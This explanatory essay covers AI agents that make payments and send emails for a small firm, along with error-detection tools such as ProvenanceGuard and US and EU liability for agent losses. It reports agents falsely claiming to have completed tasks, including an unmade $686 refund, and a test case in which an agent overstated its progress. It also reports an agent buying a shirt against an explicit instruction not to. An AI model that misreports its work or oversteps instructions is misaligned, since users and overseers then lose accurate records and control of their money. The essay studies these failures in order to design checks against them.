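*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "request $30 from Daniel". The agent calls a tool that sends money, so the user pays Daniel $30 instead of asking for it. A description such as "I'll take care of the $30 with Daniel" would fit either action, and a user who read only that could easily approve the payment. In another of their examples, the agent picks the right tool but transfers $300 instead of $30.

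Both errors are visible in the tool call, so a request built from the call would show them, provided the reviewer's screen displays the call that will actually run. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after the people who approved its transfers signed a transaction that differed from the one on their screens.

An agent can also guess what the user meant. She et al. describe a user who tells an agent to "handle" a payment request. The agent pays it, although the user might have wanted to reject it. A user might also say "send Anna the contract" when the firm works with two people called Anna. The approval request would show a real contact and the right contract, so only someone who knows which Anna the user meant could spot a mistake. Software can help by adding a line such as "Two contacts match 'Anna'".

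A description can be true and still leave out an effect. Suppose the firm has scheduled a tax payment of €5,800 for the day after it pays Harlow Print. The description "I will pay the March invoice" is accurate, and the preview correctly shows a remaining balance of €5,420, but the tax payment will fail because the account is €380 short. The bank has a record of both payments, so a preview that included scheduled payments would show the problem. But neither the firm nor its bank has a record showing that 46 people will read the notice to Harlow Print.

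Sometimes the agent is deceived and repeats a false claim. Suppose a fraudster sends the firm a convincing invoice in Harlow Print's name, with a new account number. The software can compare that number with the one on file. But if the agent updated the supplier record last week from an email by the same fraudster, the two numbers will match. To confirm the account number, someone has to call Harlow Print on a phone number the firm had before either message arrived.

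People also make false claims by mistake. If Harlow Print's bookkeeper overlooks the payment and writes that the invoice is still unpaid, the agent may apologise and ask to pay again. The preview's duplicate check should catch the second payment. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests agents in similar situations, where someone wrongly tells them that correct work is faulty, and describes how they then damage that work.

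Even if the request is accurate and complete, the other party may react unexpectedly. Suppose the colours in some of the brochures are faded, and the firm's owner hopes to negotiate a discount. Harlow Print may take payment in full as a sign that the firm is satisfied and refuse the discount. Or one of the 46 readers may also supply the firm and write to ask why Harlow Print is paid sooner.

| Failure | Example | How it shows | Earlier step that could catch it |
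|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool or argument | The agent pays $30 instead of requesting it | Money leaves the account | An approval request with the exact call |
| Guessed target | The contract goes to the wrong Anna | The right Anna asks where it is | A question to the user before the agent writes the email |
| Omitted effect that the firm's software can compute | The tax payment fails | The bank reports a failed payment | A preview that includes scheduled payments |
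| Omitted effect in someone else's system | 46 people read the notice | A stranger replies, or nobody ever mentions it | A question to Harlow Print, if it answers |
| False premise | The firm pays a forged invoice | The real supplier sends a reminder | A call to a number the firm already had |
| Unforeseen response | Harlow Print refuses a discount | The refusal | None, though a delay or a smaller payment may limit the harm |

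Some errors don't fit into one row. For example, an attachment may break a rule only because of what the agent exported earlier, or another program may alter a call after it has been approved.

An approval request cannot show how other people will respond to an action, or what the action will do inside a system that neither the software nor the reviewer can inspect. It also cannot expose a false premise if every source the firm checks repeats it. The request can list these things as unknown, but the reviewer will not learn more about them by reading it more carefully. They can only refuse or ask someone outside the firm.

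### Tracing a call back to its evidence

Software can look for wrong tools, wrong arguments and guesses before a reviewer sees the request. ProvenanceGuard (She et al.) checks whether the evidence available to the agent supports a tool call. It uses a language model to run three checks in order and blocks the call as soon as one fails.

The program begins by checking whether the tool is relevant to the step the agent is working on. It then looks for the source of each argument. If *a* is the set of arguments, each with a name *p* and a value *v*, and *E* is the evidence in the user's request and earlier tool results, the condition is

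for every (*p*, *v*) in *a*, there is some *e* in *E* from which *v* follows

The value does not have to appear word for word in the request. For example, $1,700 follows from a request that mentions two months' rent at $850 a month, but $300 does not follow from a request that mentions $30.

The last check looks for whether the agent guessed. The model identifies which actions the evidence would support without seeing the agent's proposed action, so that it doesn't just justify the agent's choice. If more than one action is reasonable, the program blocks the call. Paying the request that the user wanted the agent to "handle" fails this check because rejecting it would have been just as reasonable.

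The researchers ran ProvenanceGuard with 11 different models and compared it with simply asking the same models whether each call matched the user's intent.

| | Simple question | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions missed, in 148 runs where the request lacked information | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Wrong actions missed, in 62 runs of office tasks | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Correct runs stopped, out of 34 from the first set of tasks | 10.9% | 14.5% |
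| Successful runs stopped, out of 326 office tasks | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The program was much better at detecting missing information than other errors, and it missed almost a fifth of the wrong actions in office tasks. The 34 correct runs are too few to show whether it causes more false alarms on vague requests. But it costs about one cent per case on average, far less than a minute of an employee's time.

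ProvenanceGuard relies on the agent's own plan to decide whether a tool is relevant, which is a weakness in the $30 example. If the agent planned to send Daniel $30, the money-transfer tool would fit the plan and could pass the first check. The ProvenanceGuard paper acknowledges that an action can match the plan while the plan contradicts the user's request. A developer could reduce this risk by also comparing the tool with the user's original words.

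The program also skips text the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, because new text has no source to trace. A false sentence in the notice to Harlow Print would therefore get through. The account number on a forged invoice could also get through, because it comes from a document the agent has read and the program doesn't check whether that document is genuine.

### Why the agent's report of success is not enough

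After an agent acts, it usually reports the result to the user. This report can be false even if the agent's description before the action was true. *MCAIR* (2026) defines the problem by comparing two judgements: whether the agent completed the task, and whether its final report indicates that it did. The report is unfaithful if it indicates success when the task is incomplete.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often this happens in 9,876 recorded runs, in which models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The final state of a database showed whether the agent had done what the customer needed. In one type of failure, an airline agent told the customer it had refunded $686, but the database contained no refund.

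The agents claimed to have completed an action in 616 of the 1,730 runs they failed (36%). Most runs succeeded, though, so if every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all claims were false. Newer models may do better, but a firm that makes 100 payments a month would not want to be wrong about even one or two of them.

False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the phone-company tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That suggests independent checks help, although the tasks differed in other ways. In separate tasks involving email, payments and other personal apps, agents recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that Advani analysed. The models in that test were much older, such as GPT-4o.

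A second language model that reads the conversation is a poor substitute for checking the records. Advani asked five models to tell false successes from real ones and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification, partly because they trusted confident closing messages. A simple program that counted words and word pairs scored 0.83. Advani recommends using such programs to choose which runs to inspect first.

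Pressure to succeed can make an agent's reports less accurate. In a programming task from *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception by agents, the agent knew that a defect remained but overstated how much it had finished. Someone who read only the final report could not have detected the overstatement.

The opposite mistake, reporting that a payment failed when it went through, can lead the user to approve a second payment. The software should therefore check the bank's records after every attempt, whatever the agent reports.

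### Checking the outcome against the approved request

The approval record contains everything the software needs for this check. Ordinary code can compare the approval record with the bank's record of the payment or the mail server's record of the email, using an account that can read those records but not make payments or send email.

| What the reviewer approved | Where to look | What to compare |
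|---|---|---|
| €4,180 to Harlow Print, once | The firm's bank statement | The amount, and the number of payments since the approval |
| The account ending 2291 | The bank's record of the order | The full account number |
| Payment today | The bank's payment status | Whether the bank has executed the order, not just accepted it |
| An email to one address | The mail server's log | Every recipient, including blind copies |
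| The text on the reviewer's screen, with no attachment | The stored copy of the sent message | The text and any attachments |

The search of the bank statement should cover all payments to Harlow Print since the approval. If the software looks up only the payment reference the agent supplies, it will find one correct payment and miss a duplicate.

The software should check a payment again on the next business day, because a bank may accept an order and then reject it, or the payee's bank may return the money. It should also check emails again. The recipient's mail server takes responsibility for delivering a message it accepts, but may still send an error message later. An accepted message may also go unread, and the log won't show the 46 people who receive mail sent to the address.

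If the software finds a difference, it should block the agent's further payments and alert a person. It shouldn't let the agent fix the problem alone, since the fix may be another irreversible action. For example, an agent that sent €4,810 instead of €4,180 might try to correct the error by sending another €4,180.

The firm can't detect every failure from its bank's records. If the reviewer approved a forged invoice, the payment's amount, account number and date would match the approval. The firm would discover the fraud only when the real Harlow Print asked for its money. It can find out sooner by regularly asking suppliers for statements of what it owes them and comparing these with its payments.

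### Recalls, refunds and corrections

How much the firm can recover depends on how it paid and who has the money. The firm may be able to cancel before the bank receives the order, or while a card payment is only on hold. After a bank transfer, it can ask its bank for a recall, a request to the payee's bank to send the money back. The payee's bank usually needs the payee's agreement, so a recall works best when the payee is honest and the money is still in the account.

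If the account number was wrong, the EU's second Payment Services Directive requires the payee's bank to cooperate when the payer's bank tries to recover the money. The firm should report a suspected fraud at once, because the fraudster may move the money within minutes. If Harlow Print received €630 too much, the firm can ask for a refund or a credit towards the next invoice.

A card payment can also be reversed through a chargeback, in which the card issuer takes the money back from the seller, typically because the goods never arrived, weren't as described, or were charged twice. If the agent orders the wrong printer and the seller delivers exactly what it ordered, none of these reasons applies. The customer then depends on the seller's return policy or consumer law. EU consumers can generally cancel online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, but this right doesn't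 cover hotel bookings for specific dates or purchases by businesses.

According to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, American Express was the only credit card provider that offered protection against an agent's incorrect purchases as of November 2026. The article relies heavily on the chief executive of Nametag, an identity-verification company. It advises customers to contact their bank quickly, dispute the payment in writing, revoke the agent's access, and screenshot all transactions.

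If an email gives a wrong date or amount, the firm can send a correction, which is enough if the recipient hasn't acted on the mistake yet. But if the agent has sent Harlow Print the list of payments to 13 other suppliers, the firm can only ask the recipients to delete it and can't confirm that they did. If the list contains personal data, EU data protection law may also require the firm to notify a regulator within 72 hours.

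A correction needs the same approval as the original message. It will reach the same 46 people, including some who ignored the first email and may now open its attachment. It should state what was wrong without repeating the confidential details.

### Who bears the loss in the United States

When the money doesn't come back, someone has to bear the loss. In the United States, the main federal rules on electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts come from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Congress passed in 1978, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*. Regulation E sets out the details. The rules cover only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so a firm like the one in the example would have to rely on its contract and other law.

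According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. Consumers are liable for such transfers only within set limits. They generally have 60 days to report an error after the bank sends the statement that shows it. The bank must then investigate promptly and correct any error within one business day of confirming it.

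A consumer who approves a payment because the agent described it wrongly will find it hard to use these rules. The consumer confirmed the payment, and the bank carried out the order it received. The rules also treat an "incorrect" transfer as an error, but a bank that sends $300 when the agent ordered $300 has made no mistake.

If the agent acts without the consumer's approval, it is less clear who is liable. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* covers a consumer who gives another person, such as a relative or co-worker, access to an account. If that person exceeds their authority, the consumer is fully liable until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. The comment doesn't mention software, but a bank could argue that the consumer is liable either because an agent is like the co-worker or because it is just a tool and the consumer made the transfer.

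Consumers have a stronger case if a criminal was involved. In one CFPB example, a fraudster hacks a company that holds a consumer's shared account details, and the fraudster's transfers count as unauthorised. The same reasoning would probably protect someone whose login details were stolen from the company that runs their agent. But it wouldn't obviously help if the agent paid a forged invoice, since the fraudster never used the account.

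Banks have started to address agents in their contracts. Wells Fargo tells customers in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* that it may treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. According to *Bankerna*, a Swedish news report (Colliander, 2026), the terms took effect on 24 November 2026, and several of the largest US banks had recently tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants.

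A contract can't take away rights that the law gives consumers. The CFPB is explicit that any agreement that tries to do so violates the law, and that a bank can't increase a consumer's liability because the consumer was careless. The new terms therefore can't make consumers liable for an agent that oversteps unless Regulation E already does, in which case the terms change little.

### Who bears the loss in the EU

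Under the EU directive, a payment is authorised if the payer has consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. Suppose the firm's owner confirms a €4,810 payment to Harlow Print in the bank's app because the agent wrote that this was the invoice total. The owner has consented to that payment, so the bank doesn't have to refund it. This is true even if the agent was wrong, because its explanation wasn't part of the agreement between the owner and the bank.

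If the payer did not consent, the bank must normally refund the payment by the end of the next business day. The payer has to report the payment without undue delay, and within 13 months. To prove that the payer authorised the payment, it is not necessarily enough for the bank to show that someone used the right login details. However, a payer who was grossly negligent may have to bear the whole loss, and a bank might argue that giving login details to an agent was negligent.

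Businesses may have less protection than consumers. The directive lets a bank and a business customer agree to drop several of these rules, including those on proof and on the payer's share of the loss. A business should therefore check its bank contract before connecting an agent to its account.

The EU's regulation on instant payments requires a bank to refund a payment that goes to the wrong account because the bank failed to offer the name check.

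| What happened | Who bears the loss on a US consumer account | Who bears the loss on an EU account |
|---|---|---|
| The customer confirmed a payment that the agent had described wrongly | Most likely the customer | The customer |
| An agent with access to the account exceeded its instructions | Probably the customer, at least until they notify the bank | Depends on whether the customer consented in the agreed form |
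| A criminal used stolen login details | Mostly the bank | Mostly the bank, unless the customer was grossly negligent |
| The bank sent a different amount from the one ordered | The bank | The bank, unless a business customer has agreed otherwise |

The table covers only the customer and the bank, but the customer may also have a claim against whoever received the money or against the company that supplied the agent. Claims against the supplier depend mainly on its contract, which may exclude such losses. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software, but not purely financial losses such as a mistaken payment.

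### What a payment mandate proves

Signed mandates, such as those in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, can settle some of these disputes. A mandate shows that the user, or an agent with the user's permission, signed a particular order or set of limits, and that nobody has changed it since. If the user signed an order for one printer and the seller charged for two, the mandate is strong evidence for the user.

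A mandate can also be evidence against the firm that gave it. If the agent mistakenly pays €4,810 under an open mandate for up to €5,000 a month, the mandate proves that the firm allowed payments of that size. To show that this payment was wrong, the firm needs the invoice and a record of its instruction to the agent.

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, makes a similar point using the example of a family holiday. The user sets a budget of $5,000, and the agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is within the budget, and every seller delivers what the agent ordered. A signature can't prove that the agent understood what the user wanted. Wagman, who founded Integria AI, argues that mandates should also include conditions such as asking before buying anything non-refundable. Software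 could enforce this, but a preference for a hotel near the beach is harder to turn into a rule.

The evidence is also spread over several companies. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate, but nothing links the charge to the instruction. Speakers at a banking conference in November discussed the same problem. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

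A firm can itself link the user's instruction, the approval request, the tool call and the bank's receipt by storing them under one reference number. This won't bind the bank, but it will help the firm show where the error arose.

### What the law leaves open

No rule clearly decides who pays when an agent stays within its spending limit but misunderstands its user. Wagman lists the user, the agent's provider, the seller, the shopping platform and the payment company as candidates, and suggests placing the loss on whichever could have prevented it most cheaply. Card payments offer a precedent. Companies that hadn't adopted chip technology became liable for certain kinds of counterfeit fraud, which gave them a reason to upgrade.

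Under that principle, who bears the loss depends on the failure. The agent's provider can most easily prevent a call that sends $30 instead of requesting it, while the user can most easily explain which Anna they meant. Nobody could easily discover at the time of payment that a customer would regret a purchase, so that loss would probably stay with the customer.

According to Fortune, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also have a federal standards agency identify or develop ways to verify that a user authorized an agent. But it wouldn't expressly require records that link a user's instruction to the final outcome across different companies.

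In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses caused by AI agents onto customers. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits.

Businesses can expect less leniency when their agents harm others. The chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies can't give up responsibility for what their agents do, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). If a firm's agent emails one supplier's payment details to another, the firm will be responsible, whether or not an employee approved the email. It can try to recover some of the cost from the agent's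 provider only if it has negotiated a contract that allows this.
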